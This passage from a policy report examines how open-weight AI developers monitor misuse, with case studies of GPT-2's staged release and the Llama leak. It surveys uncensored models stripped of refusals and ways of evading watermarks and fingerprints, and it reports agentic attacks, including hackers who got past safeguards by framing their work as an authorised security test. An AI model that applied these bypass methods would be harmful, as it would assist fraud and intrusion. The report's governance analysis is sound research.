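| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open weights | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Hosted | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Hosted | 0% | 14% | 43% |
| Average of all 13 companies | | 25% | 29% | 43% |

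IBM's scores suggest that open weights alone don't explain the zeros. A developer can't report information it doesn't have, but the researchers often gave a point to a company that admitted it lacked the information. IBM explained that it did not have usage details from the businesses that deploy its models, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek could have made similar admissions.

The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts the index, reproduces a submission by Meta's staff with the researchers' scores. Meta earned its only impact point for case studies of Llama's benefits. It earned two monitoring points, for paying people who find security flaws and for its rules on disclosing them. Meta therefore had a reporting channel outside its safety framework, though for faults in its products rather than crimes committed with them. Its entry on reporting misuse incidents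 reads "Not disclosed". Meta also earned points for telling people what they may not do with Llama, but none for explaining how, or how often, it enforces those rules.

A company that scored zero for misuse reporting may still act on the reports it receives. To earn the point, it had to explain how to submit a report, how fast it would respond, and whether and when it would publish the results, so a company with a working mailbox but no published timetable would score zero. Wan and colleagues are also inconsistent about Meta's total. They give 28 out of 100 in one passage, but their averages for Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek together are 30 in one place and 25.3 in another. It is safer to rely on the scores for individual indicators.

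Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, so the researchers searched public documents, and a Chinese speaker checked those in Chinese. The researchers concede that both companies may answer to the Chinese government in ways the indicators do not capture. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, did not reply to the researchers' invitation, and NVIDIA declined, so neither has a score. Google's and Mistral's scores are for hosted models and may not reflect how the companies treat their open-weight ones.

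### The promises side by side

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice commit to monitoring their most advanced models after release and to tracking and reporting serious incidents. Tse and colleagues note that these commitments cover openly licensed models. When Wan and colleagues published the index, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not.

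In the next table, "silent" means the document in the first column contains no such promise, and "not measured" means the Transparency Index has no indicator for it.

| Developer and document | Monitoring promised | Reporting channel | Takedown promised | Effect on later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, framework version 2 | Checks on safeguards; research into better methods | Silent on how outsiders report misuse | Silent | Counts reported incidents from "relevant" models |
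| Z.ai and Concordia AI, framework by Tse and colleagues | Recommended, through indirect signals | Recommended, with no address | Silent; "ecosystem-level responses" for red models | Recommended |
| Thinking Machines, July 2026 statement | At hosted stages | Silent | Silent | Each release informs the next; stop conditions to follow |
| NVIDIA, framework by Simkin and colleagues | Yes, mainly where it controls access | Page for security flaws | An option, as a last resort | Serious or frequent harm prompts reassessment |
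| Google, terms for older Gemma models | Silent | Silent | Right to demand deletion, but no promise | Silent |
| Google, Gemma 4 licence | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 licence | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Mistral, EU code and Transparency Index | EU code, for its most advanced models | Some monitoring disclosures, for a hosted model | Not measured | Not measured |
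| Alibaba, Transparency Index | No points | No points | Not measured | Not measured |
| DeepSeek, Transparency Index | No points | No points | Not measured | Not measured |

No developer promises in these documents to ask a hub to remove a harmful derivative. Developers have some reason to be cautious, because they would have to find the derivatives and decide which were harmful, and under a permissive licence they often could not claim that the uploader had broken its terms. But anyone can report a model that breaks a hub's own rules, so developers could promise to report such models whatever licence they use.

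Meta, Thinking Machines and NVIDIA allow experience with one model to affect the next, and Tse and colleagues recommend this. None of them specifies what kind or amount of misuse would delay a release or keep the weights private. A company could therefore study serious misuse of its last model and publish the next one on schedule without contradicting anything it had written.

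## What can be seen of a released model: uncensored copies on Hugging Face

Most developers' frameworks don't specify how a company would find out that people were misusing its downloaded weights. Z.ai and Concordia AI suggest inspecting the derivatives people upload to public hubs. The obvious ones to inspect are uncensored models, whose makers have deliberately removed the refusals the original developer trained into them. People want these models for adult fiction and for testing the security of their own systems, but also for fraud and malware.

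The AI security company 10a Labs published the survey *Uncensored Open-weight Models* in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for uncensored models, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software built on them. The data run from January 2024 to early March 2026.

### Counting the models

The researchers searched Hugging Face's listings with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. They found 17,727 candidates and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 classed 3,471 as original uncensored models, 8,164 as repackaged copies of uncensored models, 547 as merges and 178 as malicious datasets. It rejected the other 30% as irrelevant.

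The originals, copies and merges made up less than half of one per cent of the roughly 2.7 million public models on Hugging Face at the time. A developer would have to search for them, and a keyword search mainly finds models advertised as uncensored. It will probably miss an uncensored model uploaded under a bland name with no description.

The count may also include models that don't belong there. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against a person's judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The researchers also report no tests of how the models behaved. They cite an earlier study by Sokhansanj, who found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse about a quarter of them.

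Other researchers' counts differ. Sokhansanj counted 8,608 uncensored models in 2025. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified about 11,000 by training a program on a small set of known examples to find similar ones. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 in July 2026 with tags suggesting they were uncensored. The methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but all of the counts are in the thousands.

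The trend within the 10a Labs data is more reliable, because the researchers used one method throughout. Until November 2025, uploaders published about 89 original uncensored models a month. Then a programmer released a free tool that automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of people or groups making these models grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. A developer reviewing these uploads by hand would have seen its workload almost quadruple.

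Meta and Alibaba would have the most uploads to review. Meta's Llama models accounted for about half of the uploads based on Western models, and Alibaba's Qwen models for 80% of those based on Chinese ones. 10a Labs attributes Qwen's share to its wide availability rather than to any preference for Chinese models.

### What deleting the originals would achieve

The Hugging Face account huihui-ai published 192 original uncensored models, and other accounts uploaded roughly 1,800 repackaged copies of them. If Hugging Face deleted all 192 originals, more than 90% of the about 1,992 uploads would remain.

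The huihui-ai account is unusually popular. The survey found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, or about 1.9 without huihui-ai. The average also obscures the originals that nobody copied. Deleting one of these removes the model from the hub completely, but 10a Labs does not report how many there are.

Acting against every original would be laborious because 61% of the makers had published only one. The copies are much more concentrated, with three accounts (mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov) making 4,205 of the 8,164, or 52%. 10a Labs concludes that acting against a few such accounts would affect availability more than acting against the makers.

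This is probably right about the number of files, at least at first. But deleting all 4,205 would leave 3,959 copies and all the originals, and anyone can make a new copy from an original. The mradermacher account converts models at users' request, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions, so there is plenty of demand that others could meet. Deleting whole accounts would also remove a lot of harmless material. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them were in the survey.

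10a Labs says that the copies "persist regardless of upstream removal". It infers this from how the copies are distributed and did not measure availability before and after a takedown. Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs could then have checked which of the account's 936 copies were still available from other accounts and compared how many people downloaded them. It states that the 936 still exist as further copies elsewhere, but doesn't describe looking for any. It also doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the files.

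The inference is still plausible. Triangle104 repackaged other people's models, so most of the originals probably stayed where they were. The survey may even understate the number of surviving copies, because the researchers counted models only on Hugging Face. That leaves out private sites, the Chinese hub ModelScope and Ollama's library, which they describe as the other main place to find copies. The researchers cannot tell how many people give up when the first link they try is dead. The removal of deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face provides better evidence on that.

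### What people build with them

An uncensored model on a hub is not evidence of harm. To find out how people use these models, 10a Labs searched GitHub and narrowed 44,705 candidate projects to 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards.

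The other 75% fell into an "ambiguous" category, for software that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 GitHub stars (roughly, user bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, so most had attracted little attention.

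The 25% is a share of public projects, so it is very weak evidence of what share of people use uncensored models to do harm. A fraudster has no reason to publish their software on GitHub, and a person who chats with a model on a laptop leaves no record there. A project may also have one user or thousands.

The GitHub data are better for showing which models people adopt. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powered 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library, where a single command installs it. New applications increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the automated tool came out, so the later surge of uploads can't have caused it. A developer with limited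 staff would learn more from studying the few derivatives that people build on than from counting all the derivatives.

Some of the makers are also easy to contact. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned Dolphin's creator to produce an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Other people then uploaded 73 repackaged copies of it. Venice.ai could look for abuse in the requests its own service handles, but nobody can monitor how the copies are used once people have downloaded them.

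### Tracing a model to its origin

A developer that finds a suspicious model needs to know whether it descends from one of its own. The table lists the main signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download count | How often people fetch a file from one site | Who they are, what they do, and copies from elsewhere |
| Declared parent | Derivatives whose makers acknowledge the original | Derivatives whose makers say nothing or give the wrong parent |
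| Access form with licence terms | Contact details of people who download from the official page | What they do next, and anyone they pass the files to |
| Watermark in outputs | Which model made an image or text that someone has shared | Outputs that stay private or come from altered copies |
| Fingerprint in the model | Whether a model or an online service is based on the original | Derivatives in which later changes have erased it |
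| Inferred parentage | Whether two sets of weights are related | Models that nobody has published, and many merged ones |

The first three depend on people using official pages and being honest. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) consider how a regulator might find out how widely people use an open-weight model to make sexual abuse imagery. They note that many of the signals on hubs are self-reported and easy to falsify, and that they are lost when a model moves to a file-sharing site, a private forum or a messaging channel. On image-model platforms, the sample pictures that uploaders post provide some extra evidence. Earlier researchers used such public information to identify some 35,000 variants capable of making non-consensual images of people.

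Companies, as well as criminals, sometimes don't disclose which model they built theirs on. *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026), a message to a mailing list on open-source licences, gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it.

Watermarks and fingerprints don't depend on the user's honesty, but they are useful only if they survive the user's changes to the model. A watermark in outputs is a faint pattern that software can detect in an image or a passage of text. Some developers add it with a procedure that runs alongside the model, which anyone with a downloaded copy can switch off. Others train the pattern into the weights. According to Mai and colleagues, research is divided on whether further training removes such watermarks. When one survives, both the developer and the police can use it. A watermark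 in an image on a seized computer shows which model produced the image, and can help investigators establish whether the owner made it or only downloaded it.

A fingerprint identifies the model itself. For instance, the developer might train the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt, then later send that prompt to an online service it suspects of running the model. The developer could also hide a pattern in the weights, but would then need the suspected copy's weight file to check for it.

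Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for attributing content can become undetectable after quantization, further training, merging or pruning (deleting less important weights). People routinely make these changes to open-weight models. Most of the uploads in the 10a Labs survey were compressed copies, so they had already been through one of these processes. Some watermarking methods are more robust, but a determined user can evade them by training a new model on the old one's outputs.

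The developer can also compare the weights of two models to calculate whether they were trained independently. This works without any mark in the original, and it can expose a false declaration. But current methods deal mainly with models that have one parent. Casper and colleagues say that these methods don't yet handle merged models, can't determine how much each parent contributed, and need to become more robust against people who disguise a model's origin.

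Errors matter more when a developer searches an entire hub. A test that wrongly links only one in every 10,000 unrelated models to the original would produce about 270 false matches across 2.7 million models, and a person would have to examine each one before the developer accused anybody. Even a correct match shows only where the model came from, not what its maker changed or what anyone has used it for.

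In a third line of research, called proof of training, a developer uses cryptography to prove that it trained a model in a certain way, for example without a certain type of data. This could help honest companies trust their suppliers. The method is currently far too expensive for large models, and someone building a model for fraud would not provide a proof.

Developers may use some of these methods privately, but they rarely write about them. Besides the language models, Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of several image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes, and found no mention of tracing in those either.

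### How use restrictions disappear

Even if a developer traces a harmful model back to one of its own, whoever made the harmful model may not have broken any rules, because many models are released under licences that don't restrict use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the 500 models it examined had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate use policy. Some developers attach a use policy to a permissive licence, but the paper argues that the two are incompatible, because a permissive licence allows people to do what the policy forbids.

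*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models under licences with acceptable-use policies were making up a growing share of downloads, while the share under unrestricted licences was shrinking. Google has since moved towards fewer licence restrictions with Gemma 4.

When a developer restricts a model's use, the restriction often disappears as people build on the model. A derivative inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but its maker has to copy the licence terms across by hand. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often makers do this. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and reconstructed about a million links between parents and derivatives, using declared parents, descriptions and file names. They then identified 1,916 parentless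 models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and followed their 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of derivation.

The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about an eighth of the original share is left after four steps. The pattern was broadly similar for the descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public information whether any restriction applied. They counted a model as undecidable if its own page gave no usable licence, if an ancestor's licence was missing, or if it merged restricted and unrestricted models without enough evidence to tell which terms applied. Only 38% of models were decidable after one step. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They set their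 threshold at 20%, so they call seven steps the "governance horizon".

*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that only 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of derivation from the original, so few people use a model seven steps down. Most of the practical damage happens when the first person to modify a model, or the person who repackages it, omits its licence.

These results depend on a program that reconstructs the links between models and their parents. The links were about 94% accurate when checked against GPT-5's judgements, on a measure that combines false and missed links. But the program also assigned a parent to nearly a third of the models that GPT-5 judged to have none. The standard for a decidable model is also strict, because a derivative with a clear licence fails if one of its ancestors has lost its own.

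Software packages lose their restrictions more slowly than models do. Xu and colleagues tracked packages on PyPI, the main package library for Python, that depend on others with a strict sharing licence. On a scale from 0 to 1, average strictness fell from 1 to 0.42 over two dependency steps, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42. They attribute the difference to software recording its dependencies in a form that computers can read. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because they measured sharing terms for packages and rules against harmful use for models.

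They also simulated rules that Hugging Face could impose. Under one rule, a derivative without a licence inherited the strictest terms among its parents. This rule left the seven-step limit unchanged when Hugging Face applied it to fewer than half of the models concerned, partly because many belonged to families in which no ancestor had a clear licence to pass on. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better, raising the limit to about 20 steps when Hugging Face enforced it for 75% of them. But the simulation assigned restrictive terms wherever there was nothing to inherit, so some of the improvement came from filling gaps with a default that wasn't necessarily accurate.

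Restrictions disappear even more often when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 87,639 supply chains from dataset to model to application in which every part had a known licence, and 37.5% of them lost at least one category of licence terms. When a model had a licence written specifically for machine-learning models, the application kept it only 4.2% of the time and usually had a permissive licence instead.

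A missing licence does not cancel the original terms. Xu and colleagues stress that they measured what the public can see, and that legal obligations may continue after the record of them is lost. The loss probably harms people who want to comply the most, because they can't tell what they have agreed to. It also weakens a developer's takedown request, since the developer must first show that its terms apply.

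Criminals may not care what a model's licence permits. Lin and colleagues examined the licences of 100 uncensored models behind web applications. They classed 25 as restrictive, mostly ones that permit only research or other non-commercial use, and 21 as less restrictive, such as the terms for Llama and Gemma. The terms evidently did not stop at least some of the people running these applications.

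### Who noticed real attacks

NIST, the US government's standards agency, held three workshops in 2025 on how to monitor AI systems in use, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another said that people can retrain models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations are not watching for it.

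Rao and colleagues list the effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring but don't try to solve it. Their report covers only the monitoring of an AI system and the parts that interact with it directly, and excludes the spread of models. That scope suits a company that runs its own system, but the passages on incidents are more relevant to a developer whose weights are on other people's computers. Participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents, that there is no agreed place to report them, and that current monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

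The developer of a hosted model may be able to do both. Anthropic, which hosts its Claude models, reported in autumn 2025 that it had stopped a largely automated spying campaign, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Two attacks that used open models became known in other ways.

The first was LameHug, malware that targeted Ukrainian government officials. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails sent from a hijacked account by someone posing as a ministry official. The team found the malware in an attached archive (The Hacker News, 2025). The malware sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the model turned them into commands for the victim's computer. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public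 catalogue of hacking techniques, calls it the first known malware to build a language model into an attack in this way. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian hacking group.

Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so the attackers did not run the open-weight model themselves. The service could in principle have logged the requests and blocked the account, but the investigation started with people who had received strange emails. The requests may have looked innocent, since administrators also ask coding models for commands that list files or describe a computer.

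The malware depended on one online service, so cutting off its access would have disabled it until the attackers found another. Hugging Face could have cut off that access, but Alibaba could not. If the attackers had run their own copy of Qwen on a rented server, neither company could have intervened.

The second attack hit Taiwan's government a year later. It was reported in August 2026, but Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, dates it to four days at the start of July. Suspected Chinese hackers set up eight AI agents, which mapped 21 government systems, looked for weaknesses and changed tactics when they got stuck. According to CyberScoop, they took more than 2,500 personnel records, then scanned suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

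Dream, an Israeli security firm, discovered the attack when it found an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the operation's files. The files showed how the attackers had organised their AI agents, but SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* notes that neither Taiwan nor Dream has formally confirmed who the attackers were.

Investigators can't count on finding such files. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes another case that year, in which researchers recovered a complete log of an AI agent choosing targets and launching attacks after a single human instruction. When attackers keep their logs private or delete them, victims have to guess whether AI was involved.

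A search for uncensored models would probably have missed both LameHug and the Taiwan attack. LameHug used Alibaba's own version of Qwen. In Taiwan, the hackers got past the safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test, which suggests that the safeguards were still in place. CyberScoop names the two open-source programs that ran the agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, but not the model they used, so a developer reading the story could not tell whether its own weights had been involved.

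Outside investigators, rather than a model developer or a hub, revealed both attacks. Two attacks are too few to show who usually notices misuse, and a developer that found some privately might never announce it. A developer that wants to hear about misuse of its weights would benefit from asking national emergency teams and security firms to tell it when they find one of its models in an attack, and from publishing a contact address.

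## GPT-2: a staged release that watched for misuse

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and looked for signs of misuse to decide whether to release the largest. It reported no strong evidence of misuse and released the full model in November. Whether that finding justified the release depends partly on how much misuse OpenAI could have detected.

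### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it usually needed a few tries. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold this model because it feared people would use it maliciously, to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It released a version less than a tenth of the size instead.

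OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other organisations could build an equivalent model, but believed that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. OpenAI initially promised only to return to the subject in six months. It first described its plan as a staged release in May, when it published the second size of the model.

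| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Parameters given in early posts | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | A large set of sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | A technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

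OpenAI released GPT-2 as a series of models of different sizes, each with open weights from its first day. Once OpenAI had released one size, the main thing it could still control was whether to release the next. In some more recent staged releases, such as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, the developer has instead delayed the weights of a single model.

### Research between the releases

When OpenAI decided to publish the second size of GPT-2, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from the model, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others might publish something similar. It also considered evidence of use "in the wild" and "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". OpenAI therefore accepted early on that it would not see some uses, and it asked experts to help infer what they might be.

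OpenAI shared the two largest models privately with outside researchers, and by August it had four academic partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin investigated whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model had been trained further on a specialised subject.

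In Cornell's first results, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team might. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

Detection was also difficult. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s in percentage terms. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 that people had written, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, there would be only 990 false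 alarms. Without a detector that good, OpenAI could not rely on scanning the web for GPT-2's text and had to look for other signs of misuse.

In August OpenAI also said that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could plausibly change this. OpenAI named both models, which makes this a more specific link between misuse of one model and release of the next than Meta, NVIDIA or Thinking Machines has published since. But it did not say how much misuse would change the plan. In February OpenAI had withheld the full model without evidence that anyone was misusing it, whereas by August it planned to release the model unless it found a new reason not to.

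### Why OpenAI released the full model

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The Middlebury researchers had meanwhile shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI therefore knew when it released the model that extremists could adapt it, but understood that nobody had yet found them doing so.

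OpenAI listed the absence of observed misuse fourth among five findings and did not say how much it had influenced the decision. The only finding it explicitly connected to the release was a further result from Cornell, whose researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI said this made it "more inclined" to publish. The 355-million-parameter model had scored 6.07, so by this measure the August release had increased the risk more than three times as much as the November one did.

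OpenAI also published the full model to help researchers detect its output. It wanted to give other developers an example of a completed staged release, even though larger language models had come out since August.

One model of the same size was already public. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the full GPT-2 and published the weights. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. They adapted another group's code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests they ran.

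From then on, OpenAI could do much less about any misuse it found. If it had discovered a serious phishing campaign in October, it could have kept its own weights private, but the phishers could have switched to the Brown model. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and had noted how hard it was to know whom to contact at other organisations. The Brown team had the same trouble and tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators without success.

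OpenAI later gave the search for misuse a larger role in its account of the release decision. In a submission to a US government consultation on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) wrote that when it did not observe significant misuse, "this gave us the confidence" to release the full weights. That account does not mention the Brown model or the credibility scores. The 2019 posts are the better guide to OpenAI's reasoning because the company wrote them at the time, and they suggest that the lack of observed misuse was one of several considerations.

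### The chance of noticing misuse

Finding no misuse is informative only if a search would probably have found it. Let *d* be the chance that OpenAI would have noticed misuse if it was happening, and assume there are no false alarms. Then:

Odds of misuse after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − *d*)

Suppose someone initially thinks the probability of misuse is 50%. Finding nothing lowers it to about 9% if *d* is 90%, but only to about 47% if *d* is 10%.

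OpenAI's posts contain no estimate of *d*, but an experiment that ended six days before the final release suggests it was low for at least one kind of misuse. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes using the smallest GPT-2 to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, a program submitted 1,001 of these comments to the US government's website. The site accepted them, and they made up 55.3% of all the comments received.

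Weiss then withdrew the comments and asked 108 people to tell a sample of them from other submissions. They classified the GPT-2 comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This was a demonstration, and the site lacked even a basic test to keep out automated submissions, but someone with worse intentions could have done the same and told nobody. Weiss needed only the model that OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish in February, so withholding the larger ones gave no protection against this use.

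Other kinds of misuse, such as criminals selling GPT-2 spam tools to one another, would have been easier to notice. The people who found the discussions of spam would have had a fair chance of finding such tools as well. OpenAI's finding is therefore reasonable evidence that no large, open trade in them existed by November. It is much weaker evidence that no government propaganda unit or careful lone fraudster was using the model.

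OpenAI may also have been watching for the wrong kinds of misuse. It offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an API. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things OpenAI had not expected, or had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company had prepared for long pieces of political disinformation but came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be a greater risk.

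These cases show that a company's early guesses about misuse can be poor even when it employs people to study the subject. With GPT-2, OpenAI had no request logs it could use to correct its guesses. Because GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2, the cases do not show that hundreds of people had misused GPT-2 undetected.

The search was also brief, because OpenAI released the full model less than three months after the 774-million-parameter version. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of ways to release AI systems, says that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Criminals also need time to adopt new tools.

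### From the smaller models to the full one

Even if nobody had misused the smaller models, the full model could have been dangerous by making a new kind of misuse practical. OpenAI had a fairly strong case against this. The four models belonged to one family, and the full version was only about twice the size of the one before. The university partners had studied the full model, so OpenAI did not have to predict all of its effects from smaller versions. The public had also been able to use the Brown model for almost eleven weeks, although OpenAI did not say whether it had looked for misuse of that model.

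The weakness in the argument is that spammers may have ignored the smaller models because too much of the text was nonsense. If so, their lack of interest would not predict what they would do with a better model. OpenAI thought people would be more likely to misuse text generators once the output became more reliable and coherent. Cornell's credibility scores only partly address this problem, because they measure how convincing readers found the text, and a spammer who wants to run a model unattended also needs to know how often it fails.

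Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview for Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) that learning from each release works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them. A forum post called *Staged release* argues that there is little need to smooth the transition between models when the steps are small. Both points are right, and they limit what a developer can expect from staged release. Experience with one model is the best guide to the next when the two are similar, but that is also when a delay between them prevents the least harm.

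After releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020, partly to earn money from its API and partly because it could not predict how people would use the model. OpenAI later said that hosting its models had let it work with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using them.

### Critics and defenders

In 2019, many academic researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and Nolan reports that some suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a thoughtful release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for its own model, Grover.

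Gokaslan and colleagues raised more practical objections. They argued that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to replicate, and two students had just replicated it. They added that large language models were the best available tools for detecting generated text, so withholding them hindered defenders. The first argument is convincing for the last stage of the release but less so for February, when OpenAI expected others to catch up and hoped only to gain time.

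OpenAI later sided partly with the critics. In early 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. As Nolan reports, he said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. His main concern was that the company was setting a standard under which it would keep releasing future models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

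Brundage's warning also applies to the argument from unobserved misuse. If misuse is hard to detect, a lack of evidence shows neither that OpenAI's caution was unnecessary nor that the full release was harmless. A developer that withholds a model only when it has clear evidence of misuse will therefore usually release it.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, defended the release by telling MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. The staged release had some influence at the time. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face had also taken a staged approach, and that the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a version of its text generator the same size as models already public.

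Clark has since become less sure about the timing. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to predict when. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. When Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the case for caution rested on what the model had already done rather than on a forecast. According to The Decoder, it had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

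## Llama: a leak, takedown notices and use by Chinese military researchers

OpenAI searched for misuse of GPT-2 and reported no strong evidence. Meta twice learned from public sources that people had obtained or used its Llama models in ways it had forbidden. In March 2023 someone leaked the first Llama model, and in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on a Llama model. Meta did not tighten access to its next model after either episode, but it is harder to show that either episode influenced its release decisions.

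### The leak of March 2023

Meta introduced its first Llama model, then written LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It planned to grant access case by case to academics, government researchers and others, under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the web forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server from which a company can have the file deleted. Other people soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

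Meta did not need monitoring to learn of the leak, because the link was public and journalists were asking about it. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a Meta spokesperson who did not deny the leak and acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". The spokesperson still defended that process, saying it balanced responsibility and openness.

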